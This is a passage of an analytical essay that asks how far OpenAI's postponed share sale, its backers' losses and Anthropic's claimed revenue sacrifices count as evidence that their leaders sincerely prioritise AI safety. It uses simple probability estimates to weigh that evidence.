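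OpenAI also had a business reason to stay private. In a separate report, The Decoder observed that the company was still burning cash while Anthropic's growth looked stronger, so investors might have valued OpenAI at less than Altman wanted. Altman instead told his staff that progress on self-improving AI might make it better to stay private for a time.

These other reasons make the postponement much weaker evidence of sincerity. Suppose that 95% of sincere leaders in Altman's position would have postponed the sale, but that 80% of insincere ones would have done so too, because of the markets and the valuation. Sincere leaders would then be only about 1.2 times as likely to postpone, which would raise an observer's estimate that Altman is sincere from 50% to 54%. The losses of OpenAI's backers are also weak evidence. SoftBank, one of the largest, lost 13% of its market value in a day on the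 news in June, nearly three months before Altman cited safety in the Fortune interview.

The delay would have been better evidence that OpenAI is willing to go slower if Altman had announced it while markets were strong and investors were offering $1 trillion. He could also have said what safety work OpenAI had to finish before it would sell shares. Postponing the sale didn't slow any model down, and OpenAI could still raise money privately. The company's decisions to pause training and shelve a finished model are better evidence because they affected the models themselves.

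The same reasoning applies to Karpf's complaint that Anthropic didn't postpone its own share sale. A leader who sincerely thought Anthropic had to stay at the frontier to influence other companies would need a lot of money for chips, and might sell shares to raise it. The decision to go ahead is therefore weaker evidence against Amodei than it would be against a leader who said he only wanted to slow down.

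### The revenue Anthropic says it gave up

Amodei says that Anthropic has at times sacrificed revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission. Such a sacrifice could be strong evidence of sincerity, but an insincere leader could also claim to have made one. To judge the claim, outsiders would need to know what Anthropic gave up, when, and how much it was worth.

They would also need to rule out ordinary business reasons for refusing customers. A company that sells to banks and hospitals may earn more from a reputation for caution than it loses by refusing a risky customer. It may turn down work because it fears a lawsuit. Or it may not have enough chips to serve everyone, so refusing one customer only makes room for another. Anthropic's very large purchases of computing power suggest that a chip shortage is a serious possibility.

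The most convincing case would be a large contract that Anthropic had the capacity to fulfil but turned down on safety grounds, and that a competitor then won, preferably when Anthropic was short of money. If Anthropic described such a case in the documents for its share sale, the claim would carry more weight than it does in an essay, because investors can sue a company that misleads them.
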